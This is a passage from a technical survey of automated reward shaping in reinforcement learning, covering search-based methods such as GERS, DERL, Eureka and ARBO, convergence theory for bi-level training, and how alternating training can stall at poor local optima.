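Usaratniwart and colleagues designed their method for clients who report only a policy's total reward. A developer can't tell from the total which actions earned the reward, and so can't compute a policy gradient from it. The same problem arises when the learning software is closed, because the designer can run it and test the resulting policy but can't differentiate its updates.

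A reward written as program text has no useful derivative. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond Scripted Search* that small perturbations can adjust the numbers in a program but not its structure, so they can't add a missing term or condition.

Search also works where the gradient exists but is zero. In the two-action example without an entropy bonus, the true return has zero gradient when z, the weight on the misleading bonus for B, is 1. A search succeeds if it tries at least one z below 0.5, and five values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 will include one about 97% of the time.

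Most search methods follow the same cycle:

1. **Propose.** The outer loop generates several shaping rewards.
2. **Train.** The inner loop trains a separate policy on each.
3. **Score.** The outer loop measures each policy on the true reward.
4. **Propose again.** The outer loop uses the scores to generate the next set, until the budget runs out.

The number of policy trainings is the number of candidates per round, times the number of rounds, times the number of runs per candidate. For example, ten candidates per round, over five rounds with three runs per candidate, require 150 trainings.

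### Reward weights and hyperparameters together

The best shaping reward depends on the learning algorithm's settings, or hyperparameters, such as its learning rate and discount factor. In the two-action example, it depends on the entropy weight τ. For the agent to pick A at least 99% of the time, z has to be −0.65 or lower at τ = 0.5, but 0.27 is low enough at τ = 0.1. If a designer chooses z = 0.27 at τ = 0.1 and later raises τ to 0.5, the agent picks A only 72% of the time.

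In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) measured how the best reward weights depend on PPO's hyperparameters in LunarLander, a simulation in which a probe must land quickly on a platform. They varied one hyperparameter and one reward weight at a time, testing 100 values of each with ten runs per combination, which made 100,000 training runs per pair. The best weight on distance to the platform changed a good deal with the hyperparameters, and the best weight on velocity changed less. The best weight on tilting stayed near zero for almost all hyperparameter values.

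They then searched for both kinds of setting with DEHB, an evolutionary method that stops poor candidates early. It trains many candidates for a ninth of the full length, promising ones for a third and the best for the full length. Each score is an average over three runs. A whole search used as many steps as 133 full trainings with PPO, or 80 with soft actor-critic (SAC). Dierkes and colleagues ran every search five times and tested each result with ten new training runs. The median scores with SAC were:

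| Task | Weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both | Both, weights chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (lower is better) | 175 | 194 | 177 | 171 |
| Ant | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 | 8,064 |
| Humanoid | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 | 5,913 |
| Wipe (a robot arm cleans a table) | 108 | 132 | 136 | 134 |

Joint search helped most on Humanoid. On Wipe, where the default settings scored 101, most of the improvement came from the hyperparameters. In the last column, DEHB chose the hyperparameters while the reward weights were drawn at random, and the scores were nearly as good. Trying different weights therefore seems to matter more here than optimising them. The joint search had the same budget as the other searches, although it covered up to 14 settings and they covered at most seven.

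A search can also use an outer score that would be awkward to differentiate. When Dierkes and colleagues used the average task score minus its standard deviation, the search found more consistent policies. With SAC on Humanoid, the variation between episodes fell from 12% of the average score to 1%, and the average score rose slightly to 6,103.

### GERS and the problem of noisy rankings

Usaratniwart and colleagues' method, GERS, chooses shaping weights by the total true reward they lead to in 25 validation environments. Its search algorithm, CMA-ES, keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights. In each round it draws 60 candidate sets of weights, ranks them by score and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. It also adjusts how widely the distribution spreads in each direction.

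All 60 policies can train at the same time, so only about 8 million of the roughly 490 million training steps must run consecutively. That is fewer than the 30 million steps of ordinary training that come first. Scoring can take another 600 million steps, with 100 episodes per candidate and up to 1,000 steps per episode.

Usaratniwart and colleagues start every candidate in a round from the policy that scored best in the previous round, which keeps each training run short. They don't use the best policy from all rounds so far, because its high score may have been luck. Within a round, all candidates face the same 100 starting positions, which makes their scores easier to compare. The next round uses new positions so that the policies don't adapt to particular ones.

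Despite these precautions, the search didn't settle. The scores levelled off, but the distribution over the weights stayed wide. Usaratniwart and colleagues attribute this to the short training runs, which often end before a policy has adapted to its new reward. CMA-ES uses only the ranking, which then partly reflects how far each policy happened to get in training. Longer runs would give better rankings but could make the policies overfit the single training environment.

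The noise also adds to the selection effect described earlier. Even if all 60 rewards were equally good, the best of the 60 policies would score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

Usaratniwart and colleagues used too few runs for their statistical test to find a significant difference between GERS and the other methods. With five runs per method, the lowest p-value the test can produce is 0.0079, but the threshold after correction for eight comparisons was 0.00625. None of the differences was therefore significant, even on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, where every GERS run beat every run of ordinary training and the p-value was 0.0079.

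GERS policies also worked in conditions outside the validation range, as long as only one physical property, such as mass or friction, was outside it. Performance dropped sharply when both properties were far outside. All four tasks give frequent rewards, so the experiments don't show whether the method works with sparse ones.

### DERL trains the proposer

CMA-ES adjusts a distribution over numbers. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces that distribution with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters. This proposer writes a reward as an arithmetic expression, and the outer loop trains it on the scores of the resulting policies, which are themselves language models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters.

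The expressions combine a few ready-made measurements. On tasks with many steps, g₁ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, while g₂, g₃ and g₄ rate the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of the episode. One proposed reward was

g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3

A successful episode with step ratings of 0.5, 1 and 0 earns 1.25 under this reward.

In each outer step, the proposer usually writes eight expressions. Each one trains a policy on 80% of the training tasks, and the policy's success rate v on the other 20% becomes the proposer's own reward. If ψ stands for the proposer's parameters and q(φ; ψ) for the probability that it writes expression φ, the gradient of the average score is

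∇E[v(φ)] = E[ v(φ) ∇log q(φ; ψ) ]

where ∇ is with respect to ψ. This is the ordinary policy gradient with a whole reward expression as the action. It needs no derivative of the policy's training, only the score.

Suppose a proposer for the two-action example chooses between z = 0 and z = 1 with equal probability, and a single logit sets the probability of z = 0. At τ = 0.5, the policy trained with z = 0 has a true return of 0.88, and the one trained with z = 1 has a true return of 0.12. Choosing z = 0 contributes 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44 to the gradient, and choosing z = 1 contributes 0.12 × (−0.5) = −0.06. Their average, 0.19, makes z = 0 more likely. If the outer loop first subtracts the average return of 0.5, both choices contribute 0.19, so the sampling noise disappears. DERL also subtracts the average score of each group of expressions, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

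Cheng and colleagues tested two versions. The first finds one reward and trains a new policy on it from start to finish. The second divides training into rounds, picks the best reward in each round and continues from the policy it produced. A new policy then trains on the same sequence of rewards. The test tasks were ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The success rates, in percent, were:

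| Test tasks | Success reward only | Equal weights | Hand-designed (RLVMR) | DERL, one reward | DERL, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 76.6 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, new variants | 71.1 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| ALFWorld, new task types | 29.7 | 30.5 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 21.1 | 37.9 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 98.2 |
| ScienceWorld, new variants | 13.7 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 43.0 | 95.3 |
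| ScienceWorld, new task types | 10.9 | 18.0 | 26.5 | 30.1 | 31.3 |

A single learned reward did only slightly better than the hand-designed one on familiar tasks, but its advantage was larger on new types of task, at least in ALFWorld. The sequence of rewards more than doubled the success rate on two of the ScienceWorld tests, which suggests that the best reward changes as the agent learns.

The gains in mathematics were smaller, because a correct answer is already a good training signal. Cheng and colleagues trained policies on MATH (competition problems) and tested them on MATH and GSM8K (school-level word problems). With a reward for correct answers only, accuracy was 59.1% on MATH and 82.9% on GSM8K. Weighting four measurements equally, including two for formatting, lowered MATH accuracy to 54.9%. Accuracy was 60.5% on MATH and 83.2% on GSM8K with DERL's single reward, and 60.9% and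 84.1% with its sequence of rewards.

The search requires far more training than the final run. To find one reward for ALFWorld, DERL trained 128 policies for 40 epochs each, or 5,120 epochs in all, before a final run of 100 epochs. The sequence version needed less training, with 80 short runs totalling 800 epochs.

### What the proposer learns

Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer was worthwhile by comparing three searches on GSM8K, each with 56 policy trainings. The final policies reached 79.2% with the trained proposer, 77.2% with GPT-4o, which saw the previous scores but wasn't trained on them, and 76.5% with random expressions. A reward for correct answers alone gave 75.8%. The trained proposer did just as well with 28 policy trainings as with 56.

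Part of this learning is avoiding expressions that fail. In one ALFWorld run, three of the first eight rewards scored zero because they had syntax errors or penalised success. By the fourth outer step, all eight rewards worked, and the average score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87. The best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. The proposer also wrote the same expression three times in the fourth step, and it scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. One training run is therefore enough to detect a broken reward, but not to rank the good ones reliably.

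### Rewards written as programs

DERL can only combine measurements that a person has defined. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead had GPT-4 read a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then write the whole reward as a Python program. Each round produced 16 programs. For the next round, GPT-4 revised the best one, using a record of how the task score and each term of the reward had changed during training.

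Eureka ran five independent searches of five rounds each, training 400 policies per task in total. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The comparison favoured the human rewards, because the hyperparameters had been tuned for them.

Eureka trains every candidate reward to the end, including the poor ones. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the training time among the candidates as training proceeds. It repeatedly picks a reward, trains that reward's own policy for about 1% of a full run and checks the policy's true return. Promising rewards receive more turns. With a budget of 15 full training runs, ORSO achieved a 56% higher task reward than a search that trained each candidate to the end. Even simple rules for dividing the time did much better than that search.

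ORSO's guarantee assumes that the same reward performs best throughout training. A reward that starts slowly and overtakes the others later breaks this assumption, and the algorithm may cut back training on it too soon. This problem is similar to the short-horizon bias of meta-gradients.

More recent methods change how the language model uses earlier results. Li and colleagues found that in one such search, on seven tasks, 77% of the candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their method, ARBO, lets a language-model agent look through the full history, including failed programs, before it writes the next candidates. They compared it with five earlier methods on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands. Every method used the same language model and 128 candidates per task:

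| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Task success as the only reward | 1.4% |
| R★ | 64.0% |
| REvolve | 65.5% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ARBO | 91.8% |

Eureka, the simplest of the five earlier methods, came second. Each figure is the best score from a search that trained each candidate once, so selection inflates all of them. ARBO's advantage was largest in power grid control, where feedback is sparse, and disappeared in traffic control, where delays give feedback at every step. ARBO brought almost no improvement with language models that lack a reasoning mode.

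ARBO used about 199,000 tokens per candidate and Eureka about 7,400. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues that such differences matter, because independent samples from a language model can often match an evolutionary search with far fewer tokens. In reward search, though, training usually takes more compute than generating the candidates. Training with one candidate for the robot hands took about an hour on average, so 128 candidates took more than five days of training time, though running them in parallel can shorten the wait.

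*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the reward together with a program that chooses what the agent observes. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) does not use a true reward. Instead, a model that can interpret images compares recordings of the trained agents in pairs, and the losing agents drop out or get a revised reward. WATERFALL beat the methods it was compared with, most clearly when the agent could see only part of its surroundings. In the experiments without a stated goal, however, the result depends on which goal the model infers, and Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several goals.

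### Choosing between search and gradients

Suppose that one policy training takes 5 million steps. A search with 30 candidates then takes 150 million. An alternating run, which updates the policy and the shaping in turn, might take 10 million if it uses as much data for scoring as for training. The comparison changes once tuning and repeat runs count too:

| Plan | Steps (millions) |
|---|---|
| One alternating run | 10 |
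| 24 alternating runs to tune the outer loop | 240 |
| 30 candidates, one full training each | 150 |
| 30 candidates, stopped early as in DEHB | 48 |
| 30 candidates, then 7 more runs for each of the best 3 | 255 |
| 30 candidates, 8 runs each | 1,200 |

Trying every combination of the settings that Zheng and colleagues tested for LIRPG takes 24 runs. A gradient method that needs this much tuning uses more compute than the basic search. The early-stopping plan trains 30 candidates for a ninth of the full training length, the best 10 for a third, and the best 3 to the end.

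The number of shaping parameters usually determines whether searching without an outer gradient is practical. Thirty candidates can cover 30 values of one weight, but only about five values each of two weights or three values each of three. Two values for each of ten weights make 1,024 combinations. CMA-ES doesn't need to try every combination, but GERS still used up to 6,000 short trainings for between five and about 110 weights. A hypergradient gives a direction for all parameters at once. Estimating the same direction by changing one parameter at a time would take 4 trainings for 3 weights and 130,001 for a reward network with 130,000 parameters.

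As a rule of thumb, search is the better first choice for up to about ten weights if the designer can run 30 to 100 trainings. It is simpler to program, runs in parallel and can tune the hyperparameters at the same time. Gradients are better for hundreds of parameters or more, or when each training takes so long that only a few are possible. If the reward is a program, search is the only option, and the quality of the proposals matters more than the number of parameters.

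Noise in the outer score increases the number of training runs a search needs. If two rewards differ by one standard deviation of the variation between training runs, the designer needs eight runs of each to separate them by two standard errors. Repeating only the best few candidates takes far fewer runs than repeating all of them, and it also corrects the winner's inflated score. The final test needs fresh data because a long search can overfit the validation score (discussed in a later section). An alternating run avoids comparing separate trainings while it learns, but the designer still needs the same repeat runs before trusting its result.

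Search and gradients can also work together. A designer can search over the outer step size and the overall scale of the shaping, while gradients set the many parameters within each run. MORSE, described in a later section, uses resets to combine the two.

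## Timing the two loops and what is proved about convergence

An outer loop that uses gradients can change the shaping while the policy is still learning. The designer must choose how many policy updates to make between outer steps and how large each outer step should be. Several theorems now show that particular schedules converge, but they rest on strong assumptions and don't guarantee a good shaping reward.

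### Nested and single-loop training

Nested training, used in SoBiRL, solves the inner problem almost exactly for the current φ, estimates the hypergradient at the resulting policy and then takes one outer step. The inner loop can be short if every policy update removes a fixed share of the remaining error. At 10% per update, 44 updates reduce the error by a factor of 100, and 88 by a factor of 10,000. In the analyses of several nested methods, the number of inner updates required therefore grows only like log(1/ε), where ε is the target accuracy.

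The designer has to choose ε before training starts, because it determines the length of the inner loop. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, by Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, points out that once a nested method has reached its chosen accuracy, more outer steps don't improve the result, since the inner loop still stops at the same error.

Single-loop training, which LIRPG uses, makes one policy update and one outer update per round, with a smaller step size for φ. The policy is never fully trained for the current shaping reward, but it can stay close to the inner optimum if φ changes slowly.

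Many methods fall in between, such as BARFI, which makes 15 policy updates per outer step. Yang and colleagues prove that starting each inner loop from the previous policy can make a long inner loop unnecessary. For a version of SoBiRL with known transition probabilities, a constant number of inner updates is enough whatever the target accuracy, because the remaining error shrinks from one outer step to the next.

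Nested and single-loop methods also spread their data across steps differently. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analyses a nested method that takes about 1/ε outer steps and uses about 1/ε² samples for each gradient estimate. The single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues takes about 1/ε³ steps with two sampled transitions each. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the nested method takes 100 outer steps with precise gradient estimates, while the single-loop method takes a million steps with noisy ones. Both use the same order of data in total.

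### A slowly moving optimum

In single-loop training, the policy follows an optimum that moves whenever φ changes. Two-timescale stochastic approximation is the theory of such paired, noisy updates when one quantity changes much faster than the other. Its main idea is that the slow quantity stays almost constant while the fast one updates, so the fast one is almost fully trained for the slow one's current value.

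Suppose a policy update with step size α removes a fraction κα of the distance to the inner optimum, and an outer update with step size η moves that optimum by Lη. The distance stops changing when the two effects balance, at about Lη/(κα), so how far the policy lags behind the optimum depends on the ratio η/α.

In the two-action example with τ = 0.5 and z = 1, the optimal logit moves by 4 per unit of z, and each policy update removes a fraction 0.0525α of the remaining distance to the optimum. If α = 1 and z falls by 0.001 per round, the logit lags behind its optimum by 4 × 0.001 / 0.0525 = 0.076. This lag, which halves if the outer step is halved, changes the probability of choosing A by only about 0.008.

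Sampling noise causes a second error, which remains as long as the step sizes stay constant. The classical theory therefore lets both step sizes shrink with the number of updates k:

Σ αₖ = ∞,  Σ ηₖ = ∞,  Σ (αₖ² + ηₖ²) < ∞,  ηₖ/αₖ → 0

The first two conditions keep the steps large enough to reach a distant solution. The third makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to average out, and the last makes the lag vanish. For example, αₖ = 1/k^0.6 and ηₖ = 1/k^0.9 satisfy all four. The outer step is then half the size of the inner step after 10 updates and 1.6% of its size after a million.

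### What the theorems assume

The argument about the lag assumes that the policy always makes progress towards the inner optimum. Many proofs get this from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition. Let g(θ) be the inner objective and g* its maximum. The condition requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every θ,

|∇g(θ)|² ≥ 2μ [ g* − g(θ) ]

The gradient must therefore be large when the policy falls far short of the maximum. The objective doesn't have to be concave, but every stationary point must be a global maximum. With a suitable step size, each update then removes a fixed share of the remaining shortfall.

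The two-action example violates this condition. At z = 1, a policy with p = 0.99 has a shaped return 0.99 below the best possible, but its squared gradient is only 0.0001. As p approaches 1, the gradient vanishes while the shortfall stays large, so no positive μ works for all policies. An entropy bonus alone doesn't fix this, because the gradient still contains the factor p(1 − p). With the bonus, the condition holds if every action keeps some minimum probability. In the analysis by Zeng and colleagues, μ is proportional to τ and to the square of that minimum, so lowering the minimum from 0.1 to 0.01 makes guaranteed progress 100 times slower.

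Zeng and colleagues also assume finitely many states and actions, with a separate logit for each state-action pair. They require sufficient exploration: every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, and every policy keeps visiting all states. This removes much of the difficulty that shaping is meant to solve. In a 20-step chain, for example, an agent that starts at a random position begins next to the goal in one episode out of 20, while a robot that always starts from the same pose doesn't get these easier starts.

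Another assumption is that the Hessian is invertible for every policy, every φ and every τ, including τ = 0. This can't hold for a table of logits, because shifting all the logits in a state equally leaves the objective unchanged. Fixing one logit per state removes this flat direction, but with two actions the return is still an S-shaped function of the remaining logit, so its second derivative is zero at the inflection point. The hypergradient requires invertibility only at the inner optimum.

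Finally, the outer loop must have unbiased, bounded estimates of the gradient of its score, which in reward shaping is the true policy gradient. Under a sparse reward, these estimates can be unbiased and still be zero in almost every episode.

Deep networks break most of these conditions:

- Their states are often continuous, and changing the policy in one state also changes it in others.
- Near the end of training, they often give some actions almost no probability.
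- In a network with ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian has flat directions everywhere.
- The critic has to learn its features during training and may never represent the values exactly.

Gaur, Singh and colleagues' 2025 paper covers continuous states and actions, but it assumes the PL condition and a minimum probability for every action. The PL condition can fail even for a smooth policy with positive probabilities and exactly representable values. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, construct such a policy with a suboptimal stationary point, which the condition rules out.

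They replace the PL condition with a penalty on the policy's distance from a fixed reference policy. If the penalty is strong enough, the inner objective is concave near the reference, and the analysis considers only the optimum in that neighbourhood. Their policy is a multilayer network with a fixed number of trainable coordinates, and the critic's fixed features must be able to represent the values exactly. This is closer to practice, but the shaping can move the policy only a limited distance from the reference.

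*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) avoids assumptions about the exact inner optimum by scoring the policy that the training algorithm returns. The method replaces each reward used in training with a random one whose average equals the original. For rewards between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The shaping parameters then affect training only through these known probabilities, so the outer loop can estimate the gradient as in an ordinary policy gradient, treating the random rewards as actions.

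This approach doesn't need a unique inner optimum or the PL condition, but it needs far more data. The number of samples grows as 1/(δ⁶ε²), where δ is the accuracy of the inner loop and ε is the accuracy of the outer loop. If both are 0.1, this gives 100 million samples, ignoring constant factors.

### Lowering the entropy weight

Zeng and colleagues aim at the original problem, in which the agent maximises the shaped return without an entropy bonus. Their algorithm starts with a bonus and gradually removes it. It uses the penalty method described earlier, with w in place of ε, and trains its two policies at once. The second policy is the one whose reward includes w times the true reward. When the outer score is the true return, one round works as follows:

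1. Each policy takes one action. With probability 1 − γ, its trajectory then restarts from a random state, which has the same effect as discounting.
2. The outer loop takes the derivative of the shaping reward at the second policy's action, subtracts the derivative at the first policy's action and divides by w. It moves φ in the resulting direction.
3. Each policy takes one gradient step, using its own critic.
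4. Each critic corrects its value estimate.
5. The step sizes, w and τ all shrink slightly.

The critics have to learn faster than the policies, and the policies faster than φ. The penalty and the entropy weight change more gradually still, which makes five time scales in total. Each quantity shrinks like a power of the number of rounds k:

| Quantity | Power of 1/k, decaying τ | Shrinks over a million rounds by a factor of | Power of 1/k, fixed τ | Shrinks over a million rounds by a factor of |
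|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic step | 1/2 | 1,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 |
| Policy step | 1/2 | 1,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 |
| Outer step | 9/10 | 250,000 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| Penalty parameter w | 3/20 | 8 | 1/6 | 10 |
| Entropy weight τ | 1/20 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The critic and policy step sizes shrink at the same rate, so they differ only by a constant factor. The sum of their squares grows without limit, which violates the third classical condition. This growth is only logarithmic, however, and a logarithmic factor in the theorem accounts for it.

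The weight τ on the entropy bonus shrinks like 1/k^(1/20), so halving it takes about a million times as many rounds. Three errors determine this rate. The entropy bonus distorts the hypergradient in proportion to τ, and the penalty distorts it in proportion to w/τ² when τ is small. The third error is the distance that φ still has to cover, which shrinks like 1/(kηₖ). With the powers in the table, τ², (w/τ²)² and 1/(kηₖ) all shrink like 1/k^(1/10). Lowering τ faster would reduce the first error but increase the second unless w also shrank faster.

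The policy also adapts more slowly as τ falls. In the two-action example at z = 1, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the optimal logit from −2 to −10. Near the optimum for each τ, one update closes a smaller fraction of the remaining distance, down from 0.0525α to about 0.0000045α.

With this schedule, Zeng and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared gradient of the true return over the first k iterations shrinks like 1/k^(1/10). Reaching a squared gradient of ε therefore takes about 1/ε¹⁰ samples. With a fixed entropy weight it takes about 1/ε³, but this applies to the gradient of the regularised problem. The detailed proof covers a variant that draws independent samples instead of following a trajectory. According to earlier work on similar algorithms, following a trajectory adds only a logarithmic factor.

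The theorem is useful for its powers of k, but its conditions on the starting step sizes are too strict to give usable values. With γ = 0.9, 100 states, four actions and the free constants set to 1, one condition requires the first outer step size to be less than 10⁻¹⁹ times the first policy step size. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so much larger steps may also work.

### The GridWorld and tweet experiments

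Zeng and colleagues first tested their algorithm on the goal-placement task mentioned earlier. The agent's reward in each square of the grid is minus the squared distance to the goal. The outer score falls with the squared distance between the goal and the centre of the grid, and rises with the probability that the agent moves down or right. They weighted the second term so heavily that the best goal position was the bottom right corner, and the algorithm found it.

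The single-loop algorithm did better than a nested version with many policy updates per outer step. It also beat a method that used many more samples to estimate the policy's response by training on slightly shifted goals. These results come from one small task, where the researchers could compute the outer score exactly and had carefully selected the schedules for w and τ.

In the second experiment, a small language model learned to write tweets with a positive tone. The language model and the reward model were both four-layer transformers. A rule-based program scored the tone of each text from −1 to 1, and the higher-scoring text counted as preferred. The outer loop fitted the reward model to these preferences while the language model trained on that model's reward.

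The algorithm produced more positive tweets than the standard procedure, which first fits the reward model and then trains the language model with that reward fixed. It also did better than alternating updates that ignored the policy's response. But Zeng and colleagues set the entropy weight to zero from the start, so this experiment doesn't test the gradual decay. They also reported the tone score instead of the outer objective, which was too hard to compute. Neither experiment involves reward shaping, although the paper lists it as an application.

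### Comparing the rates

Convergence rates are comparable only if ε means the same thing in each. In the following table, ε is the expected squared length of the outer gradient. The last column omits constant and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the rates compare but not how many samples a real task would need.

| Result | Schedule | Inner problem | Samples | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
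| F²SA (2023) | Single loop | General optimisation, strongly convex | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |
| Yang and colleagues (2025) | Nested | Finite states, fixed entropy weight | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |
| Gaur and colleagues (2025) | Nested | Continuous states, PL condition | 1/ε³ | 1,000 |
| Zeng and colleagues (2026) | Single loop | Finite states, fixed entropy weight | 1/ε³ | 1,000 |
| Zeng and colleagues (2026) | Single loop | Finite states, vanishing entropy weight | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion |
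| *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) | Nested | Policies close to Boltzmann policies | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Gaur and colleagues (2026) | Single loop | Optimum near a reference policy | 1/ε² | 100 |

Kwon and colleagues developed F²SA as a general bi-level method, and Zeng and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning. The table omits the 2024 analyses of PARL and of Shen and colleagues' penalty method because they count outer steps rather than samples. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) obtains 1/ε³ when the inner problem is a game between two opponents.

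Some published comparisons appear to mix units. For a general bi-level method by Chen, Xu and Zhang, the table in the 2025 paper by Gaur and colleagues lists 1/ε⁶ samples, while Zeng and colleagues list 1/ε³. The two figures agree if ε is the length of the gradient in the first and its squared length in the second. In that case, the improvement from 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε³ that the 2025 paper reports for general bi-level problems is only a change of unit. If ε measures squared length, a designer who wants a gradient of length 0.1 needs ε = 0.01. That takes 10,000 samples at 1/ε², a million at 1/ε³ and 10²⁰ at 1/ε¹⁰.

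The guarantees also differ in which φ they cover. Zeng and colleagues bound the gradient at the best φ found during training, but in a real run nobody knows which φ that was. Gaur and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, bound the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen round, so the designer can get a φ covered by the guarantee by picking a round at random.

The two results with 1/ε² both avoid the noise from dividing a small difference by w. The nested method does so by using the closed form for Boltzmann policies. The single-loop method of Gaur and colleagues keeps the division but evaluates both policies on the same trajectories, weighted by how likely each policy was to produce them, so most of the noise cancels. In the two-action example with w = 0.01, distinguishing the gradient from zero required 190,000 actions per policy with separate samples, but requires only a few actions with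 weighted shared samples.

The single-loop method also keeps the ratio between the outer and policy steps constant, so not every convergence proof requires that ratio to shrink to zero. In a test with continuous states and two actions, the squared gradient fell at about the predicted rate. Over five runs on a simulated walking task, the single-loop method earned higher average returns than an adapted version of the 2025 method.

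A lower bound by Ji, which Gaur and colleagues cite, suggests that 1/ε² may be hard to improve. For general bi-level problems with a strongly convex inner level, the bound rules out a better rate for a broad class of methods that use only first derivatives. It doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning problems, which have more structure.

All these rates describe how quickly a method reaches a stationary point, which may be far from the best shaping. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a small example with several stationary points, in which a leader sets incentives for two agents. The leader earns 6 if the agents reach one joint state, 5 if they reach either of two others, and nothing otherwise.

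A small gradient can also occur where the policy is very poor. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1 and z = 1, the hypergradient is −0.0009, so its square is far below ε = 0.1 before the outer loop takes a step. The agent's true return at that point is 0.00005 out of a possible 1.

### The step ratio in the two-action example

Without an entropy bonus, the two-action example shows how much can depend on the ratio of the step sizes. Let both steps be very small, and let β be the ratio of the outer step to the inner one. The outer loop uses the one-step meta-gradient. In each round, the policy update changes p by

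α p²(1 − p)²(1 − 2z)

and the outer update changes z by

−2βα p²(1 − p)²

Dividing the second change by the first removes α and all the factors that contain p:

dz/dp = −2β/(1 − 2z)

If training starts from p = 0.5 and z = 1, the path that solves this equation is

z − z² = β(1 − 2p)

At first, z is above 0.5, so the shaped reward favours B and p falls. Meanwhile, the outer loop lowers z. The policy recovers only if z drops below 0.5 before p reaches zero. At z = 0.5, the left side of the path equation is 0.25, while the right side can't exceed β. The policy therefore recovers only if β is greater than 1/4:

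| Ratio β | Lowest p | Final p | Final z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 1 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 1 | −0.62 |

The zeros and ones are limits that p approaches but never reaches. With β = 0.1, the agent settles on the wrong action and z stops at 0.89, because the meta-gradient vanishes as the policy becomes deterministic. With β = 1, the outer loop corrects the reward in time. Slowing the outer loop, as two-timescale theory recommends, makes the result worse here. Nested training corresponds to a β close to zero and leaves z near 1.

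The example doesn't contradict the theorems, because it violates their assumptions. They require a unique inner optimum that varies smoothly with φ, but here the optimal logit jumps from plus to minus infinity as z rises past 0.5, and the Hessian is zero at that tie. The theorem for a vanishing entropy weight also excludes this case, because it requires an invertible Hessian even at τ = 0. Also, z = 0.89 is a stationary point, because small changes in z don't affect the fully trained policy.

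An entropy bonus with τ = 0.5 changes the outcome at β = 0.1. The probability of choosing A falls to about 0.21, then rises again as z drops. The policy stays stochastic at every finite z, so the meta-gradient never reaches zero. After the probability recovers, z keeps falling more and more slowly until it reaches the designer's bound.

With τ = 0.1, the agent also recovers eventually, but the policy becomes so close to deterministic that z takes thousands of times as many rounds to fall below 0.5. A training run of ordinary length would end while the agent was still choosing B.

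## How alternating training goes wrong and how to detect it

When the true return stops improving in an alternating run, the outer loop may have settled on poor weights, or it may be receiving a wrong gradient or none at all. The policy may also have stopped responding to changes in the reward. The learning curve alone doesn't show which of these happened, but each cause leaves different traces in the logs and needs a different remedy.

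### Poor local optima

A hypergradient describes only how the true return changes near the current shaping. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequences in a version of cartpole where the agent must balance the pole and move the cart to the right. The true reward is 100 for surviving all 100 steps. One heuristic gives a point for each step survived, and another gives a point when the cart is far enough to the right. A third works against the task by taking a point away whenever the agent takes the same action as a standard balancing controller would.

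With implicit hypergradients, the agents reached a success rate of 30%, better than with constant random weights. When the program also reset the weights to new random values every five outer updates, the rate rose to 50%, about the same as with the best fixed weights from a grid search. Each method had only ten runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

A run stuck at a poor local optimum has a low true return, and its weights have almost stopped moving. The clearest sign is that runs from different starting weights level off at different returns. Xie and colleagues trained policies for the Walker2d robot with about 100 random sets of weights, and the success rates formed a rugged surface with many peaks. Some of that ruggedness may be noise, since they trained only one policy per set.

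Their method, MORSE, adds jumps to the outer loop. The agent trains on a weighted sum of the true reward and the heuristics, and a network computes the weights from the state. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The inner loop trains the policy, usually with PPO.
2. At regular intervals, the outer loop adjusts the weights in 3 to 10 small steps along the implicit hypergradient.
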